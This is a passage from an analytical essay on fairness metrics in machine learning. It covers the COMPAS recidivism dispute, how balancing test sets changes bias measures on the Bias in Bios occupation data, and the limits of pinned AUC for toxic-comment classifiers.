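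- Balance for the positive class: positives have the same average score in both groups.

By the theorem, all three can hold at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

Let x be the average score of positives and y the average score of negatives. If p is the share of positives in a group, the group's average score is px + (1 − p)y, and calibration makes this equal to p. Rearranging gives y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, so every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0.

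When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, for instance by giving everyone the base rate, but it doesn't have to. As the figures above show, COMPAS would still have unequal error rates on a fully balanced version of the Broward data. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can almost meet the three conditions only if base rates are almost equal or prediction is almost perfect. They do not recommend one condition over another.

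### An accidental change in the test mix

ProPublica's records ended around 1 April 2016, so people scored after 1 April 2014 could not be followed for a full two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped these people only if they had not reoffended, and had wrongly kept 998 who had. Removing them cut the number of reoffenders from 3,251 to 2,253 and the recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

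The error amounts to an experiment on test-set balance because it changes only the number of reoffenders, while the scores and the 3,963 non-reoffenders stay the same. The table uses Barenstein's counts by race. Each gap is the Black value minus the white value, calculated before rounding.

| | Black defendants, before → after | White defendants, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
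| Base rate | 0.51 → 0.43 | 0.39 → 0.30 | +0.12 → +0.13 |
| FPR | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.23 → 0.23 | +0.21 → +0.21 |
| TPR | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.52 → 0.51 | +0.20 → +0.21 |
| Precision | 0.63 → 0.55 | 0.59 → 0.49 | +0.04 → +0.06 |
| Selection rate | 0.59 → 0.57 | 0.35 → 0.32 | +0.24 → +0.25 |
| Accuracy | 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.69 | −0.03 → −0.06 |

This is close to the pattern that the formulas predict when a test set loses a similar fraction of positives from every group. FPR does not change, because the correction removes no negatives. TPR could have fallen, because the 998 people removed had reoffended within a shorter window than everyone else, and COMPAS might have labelled them higher risk more often. But it had labelled 62% of them higher risk, compared with 63% of the other reoffenders, so TPR barely changes.

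Precision falls by 8 points for Black defendants and 11 points for white defendants. The gap between the groups keeps its direction, as expected, but grows by half. It would have stayed at about 0.04 if the correction had removed the same fraction of reoffenders from both groups. But the correction removed 33% of white and 29% of Black reoffenders, which lowered the odds of being positive more for white defendants.

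Correcting the error barely changes overall accuracy, from 65.4% to 65.8%, and Barenstein lists accuracy among the measures that the error hardly affects. But accuracy falls for Black defendants and rises for white defendants, and the gap between them doubles. COMPAS classifies Black reoffenders correctly more often (TPR 0.72) than Black non-reoffenders (true negative rate 0.55), so its accuracy for Black defendants falls when the data contain fewer reoffenders. For white defendants the two rates are 0.52 and 0.77, so accuracy rises.

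The correction doesn't change ProPublica's central finding, but it invalidates one of its supporting arguments. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica had said that the software underestimated reoffending by white defendants, since it put 35% of them in the higher-risk category and 39% reoffended. In the corrected data, the figures are 32% and 30%, a slight overestimate. For Black defendants, the overestimate grows from 8 percentage points (59% rated higher-risk, 51% reoffended) to 14 (57% and 43%).

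The evidence also weakens Northpointe's claim of equal precision. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, a statistical paper from January 2026, had already found a significant difference in precision between Black and white defendants in ProPublica's original file, and the gap is wider in the corrected data. This gap doesn't support ProPublica, however, because a higher-risk label is wrong more often for white defendants.

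Precision measured in one place is also a poor guide to precision where the base rate is different. For violent reoffending, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates a precision of 47% in the Broward data, where the base rate is 17.3%. Rearrest for a violent felony before trial is typically much rarer, at 2–5%. If the likelihood ratio stayed the same, precision would be 18% at a base rate of 5% and 8% at a base rate of 2%.

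### What each side took fairness to require

ProPublica focuses on defendants who will not reoffend, and holds that their chance of being labeled high-risk should not depend on race. Chouldechova illustrates the harm with a simple sentencing rule that gives higher-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Under this rule, the difference in average penalty between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend equals the FPR gap multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the maximum penalty is jail and the minimum is no jail, Black non-reoffenders are 1.9 times as likely as white non-reoffenders to go to jail.

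Northpointe, like Flores and colleagues, took the viewpoint of a judge, who knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will reoffend. They consider a score fair if it means the same for everyone, a definition that Flores and colleagues take from professional standards for educational and psychological tests. On this view, higher average scores for one group are not bias as long as the group's outcomes differ accordingly.

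The second position draws support from Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument that unequal risk distributions produce unequal error rates even under a single threshold. The philosopher Robert Long, in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), also argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and questions the assumption behind talk of a "trade-off" that both measures capture something important. On the other side, differences in defendants' criminal records explain only part of the FPR gap. Chouldechova found that, among non-reoffenders, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge. Because risk can differ in ways these variables miss, the adjusted figure does not show whether the score treats equal risks unequally.

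The sides also disagreed about the test population. Flores and colleagues objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scale for people on supervision after a conviction, whereas ProPublica had tested it only on people awaiting trial. ProPublica had chosen them because Broward County mainly used the score to decide whom to release before trial. That choice is more representative for judging how the county's use of COMPAS affected its defendants, but it is a weaker basis for conclusions about the tool in the setting Northpointe designed it for.

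### Rearrest is not reoffending

Every figure so far uses rearrest to measure reoffending, but many offenders go unidentified. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another, bias metrics computed from arrests can show false gaps between the groups or hide real ones.

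In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 Black defendants and 500 of 1,000 white defendants reoffend. A classifier labels 70% of reoffenders and 30% of non-reoffenders higher risk in both groups, so every metric is the same for both groups. Police catch 80% of the Black reoffenders and 60% of the white ones, whatever their label. The test set counts the reoffenders they miss as non-reoffenders.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
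|---|---|---|
| FPR, true reoffending | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| FPR, rearrest | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Precision, true reoffending | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Precision, rearrest | 0.56 | 0.42 |

When reoffending is measured by rearrest, the classifier looks biased against white defendants on both metrics, because more of the white "false positives" are reoffenders whom police did not catch. If policing in Broward County followed this pattern, the real FPR gap could be larger than the one ProPublica measured. Calibration would be equally unreliable, because it also depends on arrests. Other patterns of policing would distort the figures differently. Balancing or reweighting the test set cannot correct these distortions, because every version uses the same labels. The Broward data therefore cannot settle whether COMPAS predicts crime fairly on either metric.

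Heavier policing can also affect the score by adding to the record it is based on. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* derives that false positive rates should then rise proportionally more than the average number of recorded risk factors. In the Broward data, Black defendants have 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violent reoffending (14.2% against 4.9%). The paper presents this as an illustration, not as evidence that heavier policing caused the difference.

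*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) estimates a racial bias of 12% to 19% in the COMPAS dataset, using three causal methods that control for the other recorded variables. This estimate depends on those variables capturing every other relevant difference between defendants, which is hard to establish from court and jail records.

The length of the follow-up can also change the finding. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, compared how quickly police rearrested Black and white defendants in the same risk category. They detected no racial difference at first. After about nine months, a significant difference appeared among low-risk defendants, and it persisted when they compared people with identical scores from 1 to 10. Part of the delay may be statistical, since small differences are hard to detect when there have been few rearrests.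 The researchers suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and social support may drive the later difference. A study that stopped at six months could therefore report that a low-risk label meant the same for both races, while in ProPublica's two-year data, 35% of Black and 29% of white defendants with that label were rearrested.

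## Predicting occupations from biographies: balancing reverses a trend

Orgad and Belinkov deliberately changed the mix of their test data, which ProPublica had done by accident. When they balanced the test set, the correlation for precision went from 0.71 to −0.89. Their data have 28 classes instead of two, and women's share of a class ranges from under 10% to over 90%, so balancing changes the test set far more than correcting the Broward data did.

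### The biographies

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected the data for *Bias in Bios*, 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations. The classifier predicts the occupation from the biography with that first sentence removed. People usually write such texts about themselves in the third person, so the researchers inferred gender from the pronouns. They acknowledge that this leaves out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

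The occupations differ widely in size, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, and in their share of women.

| Occupation | Women's share |
|---|---|
| Dietitian | 92.8% |
| Nurse | 90.8% |
| Teacher | 60.2% |
| Journalist | 49.5% |
| Physician | 49.4% |
| Professor | 45.1% |
| Software engineer | 15.8% |
| Surgeon | 14.8% |
| Rapper | 9.7% |

De-Arteaga and colleagues were concerned with online recruiting, where software searches for people with a given job, and they measured the TPR gap for each occupation. One of their classifiers, which considers only which words a biography contains, recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier found, so a recruiter relying on it would see a profession even more male than the real one. On a balanced test set with the same TPRs, women would be 50%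 of the surgeons and 43% of those found, and the TPR gap would still be −16.5 points.

Across occupations, the TPR gap (women minus men) rose with the share of women, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.86 for three kinds of classifier. The researchers then "scrubbed" the biographies by deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". The gaps shrank and accuracy stayed about the same, but the correlations were still 0.71 to 0.74. A separate classifier could correctly guess a person's gender from the scrubbed text about two thirds of the time. That test used equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations. With the original mix, the classifier could have done well just by recognising occupations held mostly by one gender, such as nurse and surgeon.

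### Nine metrics on three test sets

Orgad and Belinkov fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on the original, skewed training data to predict occupations. They tested it on the original test data and on two versions with as many women as men in every occupation, one oversampled and one subsampled. As before, the correlations are with women's share of each occupation, and the sums are of absolute gaps. For separation, sufficiency and independence, a larger number means a greater departure from the condition.

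| Metric | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TPR, sum | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| FPR, correlation | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| FPR, sum | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Precision, correlation | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Precision, sum | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

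Someone who reported only TPR would conclude that balancing makes no difference. With only separation, they would conclude that the oversampled test shows a tenth as much bias as the original test, and with only sufficiency, that the subsampled test shows almost five times as much as the original.

### Why precision changes direction

The FPR correlation of about 0.6 shows that the higher the share of women in an occupation, the more the classifier tends to wrongly assign women to it, compared with men. For example, it labels too many women as nurses and too many men as surgeons.

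These mistakes barely affect precision on the original test data. Most women labelled "nurse" are nurses, because the data contain so many female nurses. Balancing removes this advantage, and the classifier's precision for women in female occupations falls below its precision for men. Orgad and Belinkov give essentially this explanation in their appendix.

The following example uses invented rates. Of 10,000 women, 908 are nurses, and of 10,000 men, 92 are, so women make up 90.8% of nurses, as in the real data. The classifier correctly labels 90% of the female nurses and 80% of the male nurses. It also wrongly labels 2% of the other women and 0.3% of the other men as nurses. For simplicity, balancing changes only the number of nurses.

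| Test set | Nurses, women / men | Precision, women | Precision, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 908 / 92 | 0.82 | 0.71 | +0.11 |
| Oversampled | 908 / 908 | 0.82 | 0.96 | −0.14 |
| Subsampled | 92 / 92 | 0.31 | 0.71 | −0.40 |

The classifier makes about 182 false "nurse" predictions for women on all three test sets. With 817 correct predictions, precision for women is about 82%, but subsampling leaves only 83 correct ones, which lowers it to about 31%. When women and men have equal odds of being a nurse, precision is higher for the sex with the higher ratio of TPR to FPR. That ratio is 45 for women and 267 for men.

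The example also suggests why the summed precision gaps are larger with subsampling (3.69) than with oversampling (2.59). Subsampling keeps about 18% of the nurses but 90% of the professors, because professors are already close to balanced. This makes nurses about a fifth as common relative to professors as they were before, whereas oversampling makes them about two thirds more common. False positives lower precision more when an occupation is rarer, and subsampling shrinks the most skewed occupations the most.

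Orgad and Belinkov treat a strong correlation of either sign as evidence that the classifier has learned bias from its training data. The sign still matters to whoever uses the predictions. A recruiter searching the web for nurses faces something like the original mix, where the label is more reliable for women. The negative correlation describes a labour market with equally many male and female nurses, and it exposes a habit of the classifier that the current market hides. (They recommend balanced test sets for measuring a model's bias.)

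### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Independence compares the distribution of predicted occupations for each sex with the distribution for everyone. In the original data, the classifier labels more women than men as nurses mainly because more women are nurses, so even a perfect classifier would violate independence. Once every occupation has equal numbers of women and men, both sexes have the same mix of occupations, and only differences in the classifier's errors can violate independence. The measured violation falls from 0.14 to 0.01.

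Separation compares people with the same true occupation, so it should not depend on the mix. But Orgad and Belinkov compare each sex's predictions within an occupation with the pooled predictions for both sexes, rather than comparing women directly with men. Their appendix confirms this definition but does not discuss why the figure falls, so the following explanation is an inference.

Orgad and Belinkov measure distance from the pool with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for distributions P and Q is the sum of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. For small differences, it grows with the square of the distance, so one large distance and one tiny one contribute more to the total than two medium ones. With two groups, the sum of absolute distances would not depend on the mix of groups.

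Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 80% of male nurses, and consider only whether it gets each nurse right. If men are 9% of nurses, the pooled rate is 89.1%. The divergence from the pool is 0.035 for men and 0.0004 for women, a total of 0.036. With equal numbers of men and women, the pooled rate is 85% and the divergences are 0.009 for men and 0.011 for women, a total of 0.020. The total falls by 44% even though both TPRs stay the same.

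This effect explains the direction of the change but not its full size. The most lopsided ratio in the data is for dietitians, of whom 7% are men. Even at that ratio, moving to equal numbers can shrink the total by a factor of at most about 2.6, provided each sex's predictions keep the same distribution. The reported figure shrinks by a factor of ten with oversampling, so something else in the calculation must also contribute. The published description does not make clear what.

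The jump in sufficiency is even harder to explain. This metric takes everyone the classifier labels with a given occupation and compares the true occupations of each sex with those of both sexes together. Subsampling may leave too few people for a stable comparison. A quarter of the 1,406 rappers is about 350 people, about 34 of them women, so a subsampled test set contains about 34 rappers of each sex. The classifier may label even fewer people of one sex as rappers. In an earlier study with the same kind of model and test set, *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) found that some occupations never appeared among the predictions for both sexes. They switched to the Wasserstein distance for sufficiency because the Kullback–Leibler divergence can be infinite in such cases.

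Small numbers cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the same earlier study, an ordinary model had a sufficiency figure of 9.45 on subsampled test data, close to the later 9.15, but a model trained on subsampled data had a figure of only 1.22 on an equally small test set of the same kind. Most of the 9.45 must therefore come from how the ordinary model behaves. The most likely cause, though this too is an inference, is the one that lowers precision. Subsampling makes nurses and surgeons rare, so people wrongly classified into those occupations make up more of each predicted group, and they are mostly of one sex. This does not explain why oversampling raises the summed precision gaps from 1.87 to 2.59 but lowers sufficiency, a closely related metric, from 1.94 to 0.74.

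### Which debiasing method works best

Researchers often use bias metrics to choose between models. Orgad and colleagues compared an ordinary RoBERTa classifier with versions trained on oversampled, subsampled or scrubbed data. They ran each version with ten random seeds and always tested on subsampled data, so differences between the columns reflect the training data.

| Metric | Ordinary | Oversampled | Subsampled | Scrubbed |
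|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.861 | 0.852 | 0.861 | 0.851 |
| TPR, correlation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| TPR, sum | 2.39 | 2.15 | 1.60 | 2.02 |
| FPR, correlation | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| FPR, sum | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.030 | 0.057 |
| Separation | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Sufficiency | 9.45 | 8.32 | 1.22 | 4.93 |
| Independence | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Subsampling the training data gives the best result on every bias metric here without reducing accuracy. Oversampling significantly reduces the summed TPR gaps but significantly increases the summed FPR gaps, so a study that measured only one of them could report either an improvement or a deterioration. Compared with scrubbing, oversampling produces FPR gaps that correlate less with the existing division of labour but are larger in total.

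The size of an improvement also depends on the metric. Subsampling lowers the summed TPR gaps by a third and sufficiency by almost nine tenths, so a researcher could make the method look more effective by reporting only sufficiency.

The precision figures in this paper are difficult to use because they conflict with later ones. For the ordinary model, Orgad and colleagues report a correlation of +0.40 and a sum of 0.015. Orgad and Belinkov later reported −0.89 and 3.69 for the same design, although the two papers' other metrics agree closely. A sum of 0.015 over 28 occupations would mean an average gap of about 0.05 percentage points, which is implausible when TPR gaps average more than 8 points. The later figures also fit the pattern of false positives, so they are probably correct.

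Orgad and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover a person's gender from each model's internal representation of the biography. They scored how easily the probe could do this, with higher scores meaning that gender was easier to recover. The scrubbed model scored 1.70, the subsampled model 3.57, the ordinary model 4.12 and the oversampled model 8.52. By this measure, scrubbing is the best method, and subsampling is not significantly better than doing nothing.

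To test whether this difference mattered, they kept each model's internal representations fixed and retrained only its final layer on the original, skewed data. The scrubbed model's summed TPR gaps hardly changed (2.02 before, 1.99 after), while the subsampled model's rose from 1.60 to 2.16. Subsampling had mainly taught the final layer not to use the gender information still present in the representations. This matters in practice if another developer reuses the model for a different task.

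Retraining also reversed the order of two models. Afterwards, the oversampled model had larger summed TPR gaps than the subsampled one (2.59 versus 2.16) but smaller summed FPR gaps (0.068 versus 0.081). Which model is less biased depends on whether it is worse to overlook people in an occupation or to wrongly assign people to it.

How the gaps are combined can matter even when the underlying rate is the same. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues trained only the final layer and left the rest of RoBERTa unchanged. Subsampling gave a much lower TPR correlation than oversampling (0.16 against 0.44), but a slightly higher sum of TPR gaps (1.62 against 1.55). In this setting, scrubbing increased the summed FPR gaps from 0.087 to 0.112, although it had reduced them in the fully trained model.

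Calculating a correlation also requires choosing which figures to use for the share of women in each occupation. When Orgad and colleagues replaced the shares in the training data with official US labour statistics, the relation between the probe's score and the TPR correlation disappeared. They had to leave out six occupations that had no counterpart in the statistics, which may account for some of the change. They concluded that correlation-based metrics are less reliable because these metrics depend heavily on the choice of reference figures.

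### Two hundred models on smaller samples

Because the full dataset is larger than many companies could collect, Jourdan, Risser and colleagues (2023) studied smaller samples in *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* They drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies. Every sample had the same share of women and men in each occupation as the full dataset. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on each sample, holding back 30% of the biographies for testing. For each occupation, they measured the gaps in TPR, precision and selection rate.

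Even with 120,000 biographies, the three gaps often differed in direction. For nurses, attorneys, architects, poets and software engineers, the same models favoured women on one metric and men on another. For surgeons, the models favoured men on all three metrics. For physicians, an occupation split almost evenly between men and women, they favoured women on all three, which the researchers had not expected.

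Most samples of 10,000 biographies gave a TPR gap against female surgeons, but some gave one against male surgeons. The models labelled only about 41 people as surgeons in each test set, and only about 15 of the real surgeons there were women. A company with a single sample of this size could not tell whether most other samples would give a gap in the same direction.

Selection rate varied least, and Jourdan and colleagues recommend it for small samples. But surgeons are only about 3.5% of the biographies, so the selection-rate gap has little room to vary. The sampling design also held the occupational mix constant, and selection rates largely follow that mix. The results may therefore be stable because they reflect who works in which job. The researchers caution against choosing a metric for its stability rather than its meaning.

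They also tested a form of scrubbing, giving everyone the same first name, Camille, and the same set of pronouns. They did this rather than delete the words that indicate gender because DistilBERT is sensitive to sentence structure. As a result, the models labelled more women as surgeons and as physicians. For surgeons, the TPR gap against women shrank, but the precision gap against women grew. For physicians, the TPR gap in women's favour grew, while the precision gap in women's favour shrank. The two metrics moved in opposite directions in 14 of the 25 occupations with enough predictions to analyse.

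Jourdan and colleagues attribute this to the definitions of the two metrics, since labelling more women as surgeons raises TPR and lowers precision. Precision usually does fall, because the additional cases are less clear-cut than those already labelled, but the definitions don't require it. Suppose there are 100 female surgeons, and a model labels 60 women as surgeons, 48 of them correctly. Its TPR is 0.48 and its precision is 0.80. After scrubbing, it labels another 15 women as surgeons, 8 of them correctly. TPR rises to 0.56 and precision falls to 0.75, because only 53% of the new labels are right. If more than 80% of the new labels had been right, precision would have risen too.

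Whether scrubbing helped female surgeons depends on how the classifier is used. The higher TPR helps a female surgeon looking for work, because recruiters are more likely to find her. But a recruiter who contacts every woman the classifier labels a surgeon will more often reach someone who is not a surgeon.

### How many metrics researchers report

Readers cannot see disagreements like these when a study reports only one metric. Orgad and Belinkov reviewed papers on methods for reducing gender bias in language technology. They took the papers from an existing survey and from the year before their own study, and counted the metrics each paper measured on a task, such as predicting occupations or translating. They left out metrics that only measure a model's internal representations, because it is often unclear how a bias found there would harm anyone.

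They give the number of papers as 36, though their list contains 37.

| Task-based bias metrics measured | Papers |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| One | 9 |
| Two | 7 |
| Three | 6 |
| Six | 1 |
| Ten | 1 |

The study of debiased models by Orgad and colleagues is the paper that used ten metrics. Most of the other papers gave no reason for their choice of metric. Orgad and Belinkov mention one comparison in which a new debiasing method beat an older one on two of three metrics. If the new method's developers had used only the third metric, they would have had to report that the older method was better.

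The review covers work up to 2022 and is not a random sample. It also counts metrics separately regardless of how much they differ. For example, it counts summed TPR gaps and the TPR correlation as two metrics, although neither would have shown any of the changes that balancing caused in Orgad and Belinkov's experiment.

### Current language models

Researchers continue to test language models on the biographies, now usually by asking a general-purpose model for the occupation without training it on the task. They still use few metrics, and these vary from study to study. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) asks models trained repeatedly on synthetic text to choose between two occupations, and uses the TPR gap as its main measure of bias. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) estimates only the difference in AUC between women and men, and only for professors against all other occupations. Because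 45% of professors are women, a model's stereotypes would be more visible in other occupations. The AUC can also depend on how the negatives, which come from 27 other occupations, are mixed in the test set.

Some methods for choosing between models also use metrics that depend on the test mix. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the best classifier, which may be a language model, while the candidates are in use. The method scores each candidate by its accuracy, minus the cost of using it and a weighted penalty for bias, such as the absolute selection-rate gap. On the biographies as collected, this penalty would apply even to a perfectly accurate model, because the women and men in the data have different jobs. If the penalty's weight is large enough, the method could select a less accurate model.

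Combining gaps in different ways can still reverse a comparison. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested several debiasing methods on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and reported both an overall TPR gap and the quadratic mean of the gaps across occupations. One method, Auto-Debias, increased the overall gap from 6.05 to 6.14 points but reduced the quadratic mean from 28.50 to 28.43. Changes this small could be due to chance. The two measures can disagree more than this, because an advantage for women in one occupation can offset an advantage for men in another in the overall gap, but not in the quadratic mean.

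With a general-purpose model, the wording of the prompt can also affect the measured bias. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) made minimal changes to prompts from earlier studies of gender bias and found that the results often shifted or even reversed. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) argues that conclusions about such models depend on the metric and on how researchers label the outputs, and that improvements under one set of choices may not hold under another.

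*On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) controls the test data more strictly than balancing can, by inserting different first names into the same 270 biographies from each occupation. Llama-3.1-8B recognised pastors more often, and dietitians less often, when the biographies had masculine names. The texts were otherwise identical, so neither the number of men and women in each job nor differences in how they describe themselves can explain these gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) similarly removed first names and swapped the pronouns in their test biographies. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the classifier. Such tests isolate a model's response to names and pronouns, but they leave out any bias that comes from other differences between women's and men's biographies.

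Nobody seems to have directly repeated Orgad and Belinkov's experiment yet by testing one current language model on both skewed and balanced versions of the biographies. The result might differ, even though precision would be calculated the same way. RoBERTa learned to assign women to nursing from training data in which nine out of ten nurses were women. A model that has never trained on the task might do so less, which would weaken the precision correlation on balanced data. The results for pastors and dietitians suggest that the correlation would not vanish, at least for small models like Llama-3.1-8B.

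## Detecting toxic comments: a metric that works only on balanced data

Unlike precision and the other metrics used on the biographies, pinned AUC was invented to compare groups. Researchers at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, designed it for classifiers that detect abusive comments. In 2019 they showed that it can hide bias when some groups in the test set have a larger share of abusive comments than others.

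### Harmless comments with high scores

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Here "toxic" is the positive class, and a group's comments are those that mention the group, whoever wrote them.

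Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of all training comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' general test set, then about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic. The classifier had learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. A website that automatically removed high-scoring comments would make it hard to talk about being gay.

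To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates, such as "I am a [term]" (non-toxic) and "I hate all [term]" (toxic), and filled them with about 50 identity terms. This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so the test set is fully balanced.

They then added to the training data 4,620 non-toxic Wikipedia passages containing the terms that appeared too often in toxic comments. On ordinary comments, AUC hardly changed (0.960 before, 0.959 after). On the templates, the summed distances between each term's FPR and the overall FPR fell by 29%. The same sum fell by 16% for the rate of missed toxic comments and by 36% for pinned AUC.

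### How pinned AUC works

An AUC computed within one group does not depend on the test mix, but it does not detect the kind of bias that affected "gay". Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with simulated comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". Comments containing "short" get much higher scores than the others, whether they are toxic or harmless. The AUC is 0.93 within each group, because toxic comments still mostly outrank harmless ones. It drops to 0.79 across all three groups combined, because many harmless "short" comments outrank toxic comments containing "tall" or "average".

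Pinned AUC is meant to show which group is responsible. It is the AUC on a mix of the group's comments and an equally large sample of all comments. In the simulation, it is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for each of the other two groups.

Since AUC is the share of toxic/non-toxic pairs that the classifier ranks correctly, it can be split by where the two comments in each pair come from, as Borkan and colleagues did in their paper on the metric's limitations. Let p be the toxic share of the group's comments and q the toxic share of the sample of all comments. With N comments from each source, the mixture has pN and qN toxic comments, and (1 − p)N and (1 − q)N non-toxic ones. There are four kinds of pair:

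| Toxic comment from | Non-toxic comment from | Number of pairs | Weight if p = 0.50, q = 0.50 | Weight if p = 0.67, q = 0.50 | Weight if p = 0.28, q = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Group | p(1 − p)N² | 25% | 23% | 34% |
| All | Group | q(1 − p)N² | 25% | 17% | 10% |
| Group | All | p(1 − q)N² | 25% | 34% | 44% |
| All | All | q(1 − q)N² | 25% | 26% | 12% |

If A₁ to A₄ are the AUCs for the four rows, then

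pinned AUC = [p(1 − p)A₁ + q(1 − p)A₂ + p(1 − q)A₃ + q(1 − q)A₄] / [(p + q)(2 − p − q)].

The four AUCs do not depend on p, but their weights do. The second row matters most for "gay", since it measures how often a toxic comment outranks a harmless one about the group. As the toxic share of comments about the group rises, fewer harmless ones remain to form such pairs, so this row gets less weight.

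### Removing half of the harmless comments

Borkan and colleagues tested this on two versions of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier. The newer version was trained on data balanced as Dixon and colleagues had proposed. Borkan's team removed half of the non-toxic comments containing "gay" from the template set. That left 1,136 of the 1,514 comments containing the word, two thirds of them toxic.

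| Pinned AUC for "gay" | Older model | Newer model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the comments toxic | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Two thirds toxic | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

The newer model was better on both test sets, but the measured improvement shrank by a third even though neither model had changed.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper by the same team, gives figures that explain the increase. For "gay", the older model had AUCs of 0.98, 0.57 and 1.0 on the first three kinds of pair. A pinned AUC of 0.87 implies about 0.94 for the fourth. Putting these four values into the formula with p = 0.67 gives 0.91, as reported. The weak result of 0.57 now has a weight of 17% instead of 25%.

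Real comments are more skewed than this. Of 1.8 million comments that the team published, 8% were toxic, compared with 14% of those about women and 28% of those about gay people. With the mix for gay people, the older model's four AUCs would give a pinned AUC of 0.94, and its main fault would have a weight of only 10%. Pinned AUC therefore tends to hide false alarms most for the groups that people attack most often.

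### Three AUCs instead of one

The replacement is to report the first three AUCs separately. Borkan and colleagues call all comments that do not mention the group the "background", and define:

- Subgroup AUC, for toxic and non-toxic comments that both mention the group. A low value means that the classifier has trouble telling abuse of the group from harmless comments about it.
- Background-positive subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC, for toxic background comments and non-toxic comments about the group. A low value means that harmless comments about the group often outrank real abuse elsewhere, so they are likely to become false positives.
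- Background-negative subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC, for non-toxic background comments and toxic comments about the group. A low value means that abuse of the group often scores below harmless comments elsewhere, so the classifier is likely to miss it.

The older Perspective model shows why one of these AUCs is not enough. For "gay", its subgroup AUC of 0.98 and BNSP AUC of 1.0 were excellent, but its BPSN AUC of 0.57 was little better than guessing. For "straight", the BNSP AUC was the lower of the two, at 0.94 compared with a BPSN AUC of 1.0. The newer model raised the BPSN AUC for "gay" to 0.84.

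Each of the three AUCs takes all its toxic comments from one source and all its non-toxic comments from one source, so the group's toxic share cannot change the weights. But an AUC that uses background comments can still depend on which other groups those comments are about. Suppose a non-toxic comment about gay people scores below 90% of toxic comments about Muslims and 60% of other toxic comments in the background. BPSN AUC for gay people is then 0.63 if comments about Muslims make up a tenth of the toxic background comments, and 0.75 if they make up half.

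In *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, Bikkanur and Zorian (2019) compare two models, and which one looks better depends on which AUC is used. Both are copies of BERT, a 2018 language model, trained on the same number of real comments. One training set was an ordinary mixture, and the other left out comments about identity groups. The first four rows below are their results. The last two are calculated from those results with the pinned AUC formula, assuming that half of all comments are toxic.

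| Comments about gay people | Ordinary mixture | No identity comments |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on all comments | 0.970 | 0.973 |
| Subgroup AUC | 0.861 | 0.817 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.870 | 0.944 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.973 | 0.927 |
| Pinned AUC if 25% of the group's comments are toxic | 0.91 | 0.92 |
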